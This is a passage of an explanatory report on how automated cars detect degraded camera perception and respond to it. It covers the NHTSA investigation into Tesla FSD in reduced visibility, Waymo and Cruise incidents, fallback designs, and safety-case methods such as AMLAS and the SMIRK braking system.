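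These results do not show how much the monitor contributed, because lowering the fixed threshold would also have found more pedestrians. Since *τ* is close to the median score, about half of ordinary images get a threshold of 0.5 or less, compared with 0.7 for the fixed version. A fairer comparison would use a fixed threshold that produces as many false alarms as the adjusted one. If the adjusted version still found more pedestrians, the improvement would be due to the monitor.

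The monitor works with any detector that gives confidence scores, and the detector doesn't need to be retrained. The two run in parallel, so the monitor should add little delay.

### Tesla's degradation detection

When a monitor raises an alarm in a car with driver assistance, the car usually alerts the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's cars do this reliably when glare, fog or dust impairs their cameras. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla now sells as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. NHTSA has not concluded that the system has a defect.

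NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that Tesla developed a degradation detection system when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, and installed it in new and existing cars through a software update. The system is meant to detect when poor visibility is impairing the cameras and to warn the driver.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. According to The Verge (2024), it was one of four crashes that led NHTSA to open its investigation. The opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), is dated 17 October 2024 and covers about 2.4 million vehicles. It describes the alleged problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, NHTSA had narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

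On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had linked nine crashes to the alleged problem. NHTSA's table lists one death and one injury in two incidents. A Reuters report in Malay Mail gives one fatal crash and two with injuries, probably because Reuters counted the fatal crash twice. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

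In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the alert again came too late for the driver to react or did not come at all. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

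The crashes do not show how often this happens. When the monitor works and the driver takes over in time, there is usually no crash to report, so crash reports contain mostly failures. To estimate a rate, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD encounters poor visibility and how often it gives a timely alert.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The crash had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

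The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It covers crashes in which FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, including those where the system handed control to the driver just before the crash.

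The letter asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged. It also asks for the time from detection to the driver alert, and from the alert to disengagement. These times matter because a car at 65 mph travels 29 metres every second and needs about 60 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². If fog hides a stopped vehicle until it is 100 metres away, the driver must be braking within 1.4 seconds after it appears. An alert that comes after the vehicle appears leaves the driver very little time, so the monitor has to react to the fog itself.

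NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which reduced-visibility conditions it cannot recognise at all. Rain and darkness in general may fall outside the letter's definition of these conditions, because wipers and headlights can often deal with them.

NHTSA requested counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct detections and missed detections for two versions of the monitor, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked how many of the training images show fog, glare or airborne dust, and requested ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. The agency could use this information to examine how well the monitor performs in situations that did not end in a crash.

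In one request, NHTSA asks for messages, test records and technical reports related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA writes that the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one specific technical scenario, so it does not show that Tesla considered removing radar a mistake.

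In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has also asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affects drivers. A driver who is not looking at the screen could easily miss a silent message, but frequent false alarms can teach drivers to ignore a loud one. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of driving minutes, and a monitor warns in 95% of those minutes and in 2% of the rest. In 10,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false.

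The same trade-off applies to braking. NHTSA asked for details of every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and asked whether any of them increased the number of missed hazards. Its phantom-braking investigation had not answered that question.

The letter also asks whether 15 public statements about FSD by Tesla and Elon Musk are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. Statements like these could make such misunderstandings more likely, but nothing published shows that any of the drivers had read them.

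### Tesla's position and the state of the investigation

Tesla says FSD requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary. On an April 2025 earnings call, it also said it had developed "direct photon counting", which it claimed eliminates degradation from glare. The technique has limits in glare as well as in the dark. In glare, raw counts cannot restore a saturated pixel. NHTSA has asked which cars use the feature and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

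Tesla argues more broadly that its cars crash less often with FSD engaged. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), they travel about 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between collisions severe enough to deploy an airbag, compared with about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Both figures come from Tesla, and drivers may use FSD more on easier roads or in better weather.

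The comparison could hide a serious problem in poor visibility even if it is fair on average. Suppose cars with FSD engaged drive 540 million miles and have 100 severe collisions, which matches the middle of Tesla's range. If 1% of those miles were in poor visibility and the collision rate there was ten times the average for manually driven Teslas, about 26 of the 100 collisions would happen in poor visibility. FSD would still appear about 2.6 times as safe as manual driving overall. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but it would also need the mileage in poor visibility to check for such a problem.

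Tesla had to respond by 12 August 2026 or face possible penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Its answers do not appear to be public. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October, still describes the investigation as an engineering analysis. The driver in that crash reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed that the system was active or that poor visibility played a part. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, and it can close the case without seeking a recall.

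## What the car does when it can no longer see well enough

A monitor's warning only helps if the car or a human responds to it. The mildest response is to clean the sensor. If that doesn't help, the car can slow down, avoid certain roads, ask a human for help, brake automatically or stop altogether. The stronger responses cover more situations but create new dangers. For example, a car that stops in a motorway lane is an obstacle to other traffic.

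### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational designs

A fail-safe system enters a safe state when something fails, as a lift does when its brakes clamp during a power cut. A fail-degraded system keeps working with reduced functionality, and a fail-operational one keeps working fully. Kees and colleagues give the example of a car whose perception would be fail-operational because it switches from camera to lidar in poor visibility. Their monitor makes a detector fail-degraded, because lowering the confidence threshold keeps the detector in use but produces more false alarms.

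Switching to lidar helps in the dark but much less in fog, and a lidar cannot read the colour of a traffic light.

A car braking from 65 mph at a gentle 4 m/s² takes about seven seconds and 106 metres to stop. The brakes, the steering and some of the perception system must keep working during that time, so even a car designed only to stop needs some parts that are fail-operational, meaning they keep working despite a fault, until it has stopped.

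### Cleaning the sensor

The windscreen wipers can clear the view of a camera mounted behind the glass. Cameras elsewhere on the body may have a nozzle that sprays washer fluid or compressed air, and a heater can clear frost and condensation. These methods don't help in fog or darkness.

Cleaning also interrupts the view. At 30 mph, a half-second spray hides the road from the camera while the car travels nearly seven metres. It is therefore safer to clean one camera at a time while another covers the same area, or to wait until the car has stopped. A little water can also spread dry mud into a film that hides more than the original spot did, so the monitor has to check the image again after each wash.

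Washer fluid runs out quickly in slush. Suppose a car has eight sensors, uses 30 millilitres to wash each one, and needs to wash them all every two minutes because of spray from other vehicles. A four-litre tank would last about half an hour.

### Slowing down to match the visible range

If a car can detect a child only within a range *R*, it should drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

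*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aR*) − *at*

With a range of 20 metres, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the highest safe speed is √(6.25 + 200) − 2.5, or about 12 m/s (27 mph). The table gives the speed for other ranges with the same delay.

| Detection range | Wet road (5 m/s²) | Dry road (7 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 17 mph | 20 mph |
| 20 m | 27 mph | 30 mph |
| 40 m | 39 mph | 46 mph |
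| 60 m | 49 mph | 57 mph |
| 100 m | 65 mph | 76 mph |

On the wet road, halving the camera's range from 40 to 20 metres lowers the safe speed by only a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Slowing down is therefore an effective response to moderate degradation.

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the range. If the software assumes 40 metres on a wet road when the true figure is 20, the car will travel at 39 mph. If a child then appears 20 metres ahead, the car will still be moving at about 32 mph when it hits them. The software should use the range for the object that is hardest to detect among those the car might have to stop for. A detector that finds vans at 60 metres in fog may not find a child until 20 metres. Even in clear air, the range on a street lined with parked cars is limited to the distance to the nearest gap from which a child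 could emerge.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already links speed to sensing for some automated cars. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, where a driver must be available to take over. The manufacturer declares a top speed for ideal conditions, but the system must lower its maximum speed when its sensors or the surroundings require it. The system must also continuously check its detection range, defined as the distance at which it can reliably recognise a target, allowing for wear over the vehicle's life.

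Slowing down takes time too. A car that enters a fog bank at 65 mph and can suddenly see only 20 metres needs almost six seconds to slow to 27 mph if it brakes at 3 m/s². It travels about 117 metres in that time, always too fast to stop within the distance it can see. Braking harder would shorten this period but increase the risk of being hit from behind. It is better to detect the fog before entering it, or to receive a warning from another car that has already driven into it.

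Even at a steady 27 mph, the car may be in danger from faster traffic. A driver approaching from behind at 65 mph has to notice it from about 55 metres away to avoid hitting it, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the same wet-road braking. In thick fog, that driver may not see the car's lights in time. On a fast road, leaving at the next exit may be safer than continuing slowly.

### Restricting the route or the service

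A car that has not set off can avoid most of these problems by staying parked. An operator can also keep its fleet off unlit or fast roads in bad weather, or close the service at certain hours, as Tesla does late at night in Austin. These restrictions work without a reliable detector in the car, but only if somebody recognises the problem and accepts the lost business.

Waymo faced such a decision in Austin over school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its signals on. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year. On 10 December 2025, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 cars to update their software. More incidents followed in January.

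The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and the company refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend service when it has documented proof that its cars break a traffic rule. He adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. Suspending service during those hours or using safety drivers would have protected children while engineers checked whether the update worked. The published accounts do not attribute the violations to degraded images, but an operator that finds a weakness in fog or low sun must also choose whether to suspend service, add safety drivers or keep operating as before.

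### Asking the driver to take over

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is already responsible for braking, so an alert only reminds someone who should be watching the road. Tesla's late alerts, described in the previous section, left inattentive drivers almost no time to react. At Level 3 the driver may look away, so the system has to keep driving until the driver takes over.

Regulation 157 calls the request for the driver to take over a transition demand, and gives bad weather as an example of an event that requires one. When the system makes the demand, it must switch off any entertainment on the car's own displays and operate the wipers, demister and lights as needed so that the driver can see out. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting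 the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it can start at once.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to resume control, but not for all. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to resume control when prompted, either after watching the road or while reading a magazine. There was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with longer times when they had been reading. The average was about three seconds in earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, many of which involved an urgent hazard. These times measure when drivers resumed control, and the drivers may not yet have understood the traffic around them.

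Until the driver responds to the takeover request, the car still relies on the perception system that triggered it. The current version of Regulation 157 allows speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph), compared with 60 km/h in the original. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres if it then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². The system therefore has to keep detecting hazards for more than half a kilometre after the request. If its range has shrunk to 60 metres, the car must also slow down without waiting for the driver to respond.

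A person cannot take over in time to prevent a collision that is one second away. In Santa Monica, by the earlier estimate, the girl became visible about 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. If the car had asked a passenger to take over at that moment, even the fastest person in the simulator study, who needed about two seconds, would have been too late. The operator in Tempe was already in the driver's seat but looked up only about a second before impact, and also reacted too late.

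Regulation 157 requires the system itself to perform an emergency manoeuvre when avoiding a collision would take braking of at least 5 m/s². The regulation applies only to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

Handing control to the driver is most useful when the problem affects only the camera. If mud covers a camera on the bumper, the driver can still see through a clean windscreen. In fog, the driver may see little better than the camera, and has also only just turned their attention back to the road.

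### Asking a remote assistant

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, but it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at information from the car and gives advice. The assistant does not normally steer or brake. After the collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The car was standing still, so the agent had time to consider what the car should do.

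Another agent in Novi gave a wrong answer on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that met an oncoming school bus. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop signs extended. It was about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather.

The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus in the next lane on the same side of the road. The car sent the agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle went by before the agent replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the signs were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

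The NTSB's preliminary findings do not include a reason for the human agent's answer. The car had correctly stopped, but the agent, who was supposed to make it safer, let it proceed. The wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting briefly. It would be safer to require more evidence for an answer that lets the car move than for one that keeps it waiting. For example, the car could stay stopped unless a second agent agreed and its own software detected no flashing lights.

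A second remote assistant adds less protection when the image is poor, because remote assistants usually depend on the car's cameras. Fog or mud that hides a child from the detector can hide her from them too, and compressing the video for transmission may remove more detail. But humans recognise some things in a grainy picture that a detector misses. They can also phone a passenger or check the weather for information the cameras don't provide.

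Bad weather could also overload a remote assistance centre. Suppose fog causes 500 cars to ask for help at about the same time, and 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per question. The last car would wait more than 12 minutes for an answer, possibly in a traffic lane. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

### A simple checker that can override the planner

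When there is no time to ask anyone, the car needs a component that can brake without approval. If the planner is a large neural network, it is poorly suited to this because engineers cannot test its response to every possible scene. They can instead add a much smaller program, the checker, that examines each plan before the car carries it out. Its main rule might be that the car's stopping distance must never exceed the distance to the nearest object in the car's path.

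If a plan breaks this rule, the checker rejects it and applies the brakes. The rule is short enough for engineers to prove that the checker applies it correctly, so the planner can make mistakes without causing a collision as long as the checker catches them in time.

The proof does not cover the accuracy of the distance the checker receives. If the camera misses a child and both programs use the same list of objects, the planner plans a path through her and the checker approves it, because the list contains nothing in the way.

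Suppose 100 plans would each hit a pedestrian. In 40 of them, the pedestrian is on the car's list of detected objects and the planner has made a mistake. In the other 60, the camera has missed the pedestrian. A checker that uses the same list and catches 99% of the dangerous plans it can recognise will still approve about 60. If the checker has its own radar and lidar, and these detect 90% of the pedestrians the camera missed, it will approve only about seven. Most of the improvement comes from the separate sensors, since making the checker's program perfect as well would prevent less than one more collision.

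The Volvo in the Tempe crash had an emergency braking system with its own radar, which could have acted as a separate checker of this kind. Uber had switched the braking system off during automated driving.

Another way to deal with a blinded sensor is to make the checker require evidence that the road is empty, such as lidar reflections from the tarmac ahead, instead of assuming that the road is free unless something is on the list. If fog or dirt removes those reflections, the checker can confirm a shorter stretch of free road and the car has to slow down. Under the old assumption, the same missed measurement could lead to a collision. The disadvantage is more unnecessary braking. A wet road, for example, can reflect the laser pulse away from the car like a mirror and leave no evidence that the road is clear, even when it is.

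A checker that brakes too readily risks getting the car hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. Half of those happened at stop signs and traffic lights, where any car would have stopped, so the total greatly overstates the danger of automatic braking. But in a couple of cases the Waymo may have stopped for something that was not there. In one, Waymo gave the reason as a "potential nearby emergency vehicle".

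### Where the car stops

If the car cannot continue safely, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which the new UN rules on automated driving call a "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance to those rules, the car should be at a complete standstill with the parking brake on. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists four possible places to stop. Reaching a safer place generally requires more driving with the impaired sensors.

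| Place | What the car still has to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | follow the lane and brake | traffic from behind |
| On the hard shoulder | find a gap, change lanes and detect anything already there | a collision on the way, or traffic drifting off the road |
| Off the motorway | drive to the next exit | a longer drive with poor perception |
| In a parking space | drive through streets and detect pedestrians | hitting someone at low speed |

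On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo car onto US 101 in San Francisco, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Poor visibility does not appear to have caused the error. Waymo was testing freeway driving, but this car was not qualified for it. According to Understanding AI, the car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres beyond the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder.

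Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles joined the freeway and drove around the car without incident. Then a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto a road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

The car had stayed within its operational design domain, but by stopping it became an obstacle where drivers were joining fast traffic. A driver travelling at 45 mph on a wet road, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, needs about 71 metres to stop. Letting the car continue to the next exit might have been safer, although Waymo had not approved it to drive on a freeway. The best time to prevent the crash was before the ramp, when the car could still have turned away.

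A Waymo rider in Miami described a similar stop in March 2026. Because of roadworks, the car reached the edge of its permitted area and braked abruptly, stopping diagonally across a motorway ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until someone towed it away. Other cars swerved around it, but there was no crash.

### What the new UN rules require

In April 2026, engineers at SAE commented on the draft UN rules. They said that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a human to fall back on (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The stop on US 101 was not in such a place.

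SAE also commented that the draft required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). On that reading, a stop like the one on US 101 would not count as a failed fallback, although the manufacturer might have to report the crash for another reason. Four vehicles passed the Waymo safely before the fifth crashed, so reports of dangerous stops could reveal the problem before a crash happens. The drafters changed the fallback requirements again before the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, so the final text may differ.

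The new rules consist of two documents with different legal effects. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement. It cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, because those countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026), and it will fail if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote. The second document, a global technical regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

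Regulation 157 has governed motorway systems with a driver on standby since January 2021. A July 2026 proposal to amend it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), deals mainly with how national authorities consult each other before approving a car.

### Moving again after a collision

A stopped car may also have to decide whether to move. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over.

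Cruise later told NHTSA that its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it protects everyone from the traffic behind. The manoeuvre worked as designed, but the car started it because it had misjudged the collision.

A Waymo made the opposite mistake in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025. A teenager opened its door at 35 mph and got out while it was still moving. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph and stopped on top of it. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off his foot, which was not broken.

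A rule against any movement after a collision would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco but would have left the Scottsdale car where it was. Whether the car should move depends on whether someone is under it and where, but cameras aimed along the road may not cover the space underneath. Sensors under the car could help, as could a remote assistant who talks to people at the scene before letting the car move.

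## How developers argue that perception is safe enough

No developer can test a car in every combination of fog, light, clothing and dirt, so the decision to put it on the road depends on an argument as well as test results. Engineers set out this argument in a safety case, commonly defined as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*).

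*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case: claims, evidence and arguments. A developer might claim that a car will not hit anyone in fog, and offer as evidence that its detector found 99% of the pedestrians in a set of fog images. The argument has to connect the two, for example by showing that the fog in the images resembles the fog on the road and that 99% is enough.

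### What the standards require

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. Higher levels require stricter development, testing and hardware. At level D, the target is less than one random hardware failure that violates a safety goal per 100 million hours.

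ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, such as missing a child in fog. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard's process as a loop. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that make a working system dangerous. They test the dangerous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known set. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process.

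ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for components that use AI, including their training data, testing and monitoring in service, and calls for an assurance argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) cites the specification to support the view that test reports are not enough without a coherent argument connecting them.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It provides criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, but Loba and colleagues point out that it doesn't provide a process for constructing one. It also sets no pass mark for driving performance.

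None of these standards sets a limit on how often a car may fail to detect a child in fog. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. The developer has to translate that definition into a numerical limit and justify it.

### AMLAS and SMIRK

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers through building a safety case for a component that uses machine learning. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, preparing data, training the model, verifying it, and installing it in the complete system. If a test fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier stage.

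AMLAS covers only the learned component. It takes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle, including the acceptable level of risk, as inputs, and its argument explicitly assumes that they are correct. Developers can therefore use it to show that a detector meets its target, but not that the target is strict enough.

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that uses radar and one camera. SMIRK is a Level 1 driver-assistance system that exists only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They published the program, the images and the full safety argument for its learned component, so outsiders can check each step. Companies rarely allow such checks. According to Loba and colleagues, manufacturers' public safety reports often only imply an argument, and the argument that the self-driving company Aurora published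 omits the evidence for its claims.

### From a claim to a permitted miss rate

The developer of a driverless taxi might claim that "on city streets, at up to 30 mph and with visibility of at least 100 metres, late detection causes no more than one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million miles." Engineers can test this claim, but no amount of testing could prove that "the car does not hit pedestrians in poor visibility", because that claim covers every speed and every density of fog.

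This claim depends heavily on SMIRK's operating limits. The system is meant to operate only on a rural road with no other traffic, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, and with clean sensors. These limits exclude fog, darkness, low sun and dirt. Borg and colleagues kept them narrow so that they could complete the safety case, which still became large.

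Developers should derive the permitted miss rate from the safety claim. Suppose the claim is that a taxi fleet will have at most one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million miles in poor visibility. If a pedestrian steps into a taxi's path and forces it to brake once every 1,000 miles, the fleet would have 10,000 such encounters over that distance. If every late detection causes a collision, the permitted miss rate is one late detection in 10,000 encounters.

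SMIRK's main limit is much looser and applies to single images. Its pedestrian detector may miss people within 50 metres in up to 7% of images. If misses are brief, almost nobody would be missed for five frames in a row, but if they persist, seven people in 100 could be. SMIRK therefore also requires that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss the pedestrian in no more than one frame.

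The researchers adapted these numbers from earlier studies and an example in AMLAS, and checked that they were workable for SMIRK, but did not derive them from an acceptable number of injuries. They also rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do little when the car brakes suddenly for no reason. A driverless taxi has no driver to brake, so its developer could not reuse SMIRK's 7% without a new justification.

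### Data and tests

The data must represent the conditions in the claim. For the taxi, that means images of pedestrians of different ages, in different clothes and postures, taken in real fog, at night and through a dirty lens. The developer must also keep the test images separate from the training images, since a detector can learn to recognise particular people and places.

For SMIRK, the team simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and distance. The images used to develop the detector show three adults in casual or business clothes. The final test used three others: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Engineers who had not developed the detector ran this test, which made it more independent. But one boy cannot represent all children, and the simulator's catalogue had no girls.

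The detector alone missed the pedestrian in only 0.18% of the test images where the pedestrian was within 50 metres. But when the edge of the image cut through a person, it missed them 16% of the time. The average stayed low because such images made up only about 1% of those within 50 metres. They matter because a person entering the road from the side often appears this way first.

The team also tested the complete braking system. They selected 25 scenarios from the 2,430 possible combinations of figure, distance, direction and speed, so that every pair of values appeared at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, it slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before the collision. In the other, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 m/s, and it had barely slowed when it hit them.

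Both collisions counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake. The pass in the second scenario is understandable because no braking system could have stopped in time. But the safety claim for the taxi is about collisions, so a safety case for it would have to explain both results.

### A monitor that increases the number of misses

After SMIRK's detector reports a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether the figure resembles those in the training images. The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs pictures like its training images well, so a large error suggests that the figure is unlike them. If the error is above a set limit, SMIRK does not brake.

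The monitor is meant to prevent braking for objects such as traffic cones. In the tests, it rejected every geometric shape that the detector had mistaken for a person, but it also rejected people.

| Result on the final test images | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |
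| People cut off by the image edge missed | 16% | 22% |
| Road worker missed, at any distance | 0.08% | 3.8% |

Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses, or about nine for every false detection removed. About 92% of the added misses were of the road worker, probably because his work clothes looked unlike those of the three figures used in development. A monitor that checks for familiarity can therefore cause the system to miss people whose clothes are meant to make them easier for drivers to see.

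The 3.2% is still within the permitted 7%. The written requirement also allows two or more misses in at most 1% of the sequences, but Borg and colleagues compare the result with a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so if the monitor rejects an object in one frame, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. This is reasonable for a cone, but if the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian once, SMIRK will keep ignoring that person. The monitor does not check objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a pedestrian.

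### Knowing when the car has left its limits

SMIRK's monitor examines only the figures that the detector has found, so it cannot detect that fog is hiding someone. An earlier version checked the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But a cone changes so little of a whole image that this version could not reject one, so the team replaced it. As a result, the monitor does not check for the clear daylight on which SMIRK's safety case depends.

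This is also the weakest part of the taxi's safety case. Suppose the taxi is outside its limits in 1% of its encounters with pedestrians, and detects one in 20 of those pedestrians too late. If its monitor recognises 80% of these situations and the car then always stops safely, the 20% it misses still lead to one late detection in every 10,000 encounters. That uses up the whole allowance, even if the detector never fails inside its limits. To use only a tenth of the allowance, the monitor would have to recognise 98% of these situations.

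To measure the percentage of poor conditions that a car detects, engineers need an independent record of the conditions, such as readings from a roadside visibility meter. If they identify fog from the car's own warnings, they will not count the fog it failed to detect. The test should also concentrate on the conditions in which the detector fails.

The argument must next cover the fallback. SMIRK relies on the driver, but the taxi must slow down or stop using whatever perception still works. Its developer could test this at full speed by blocking a camera or driving into artificial fog, then checking whether the taxi hits pedestrians or obstructs other vehicles as it comes to a stop. A test that starts with a stationary car or a perfect warning would leave out the most dangerous part.

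The safety case should end with the risks that remain. AMLAS requires a log of known errors, and SMIRK's log includes errors involving partly visible people and distant children. Loba and colleagues recommend a separate argument for why the evidence can be trusted, and suggest that reviewers look for reasons a claim might be false. Reviewers of the taxi's safety case, for example, might ask whether the taxi had ever encountered a road worker in fog.

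A safety case can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases change little once a design is approved, while AI systems keep changing. If the developer retrains the detector to recognise road workers, it may become worse at recognising other people, and the old test results no longer show how it performs.

### How many miles would prove it

Driving without a failure does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If failures occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without one is e^(−*rN*). This chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. After *N* miles with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

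*r* ≈ 3/*N*

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate per mile). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

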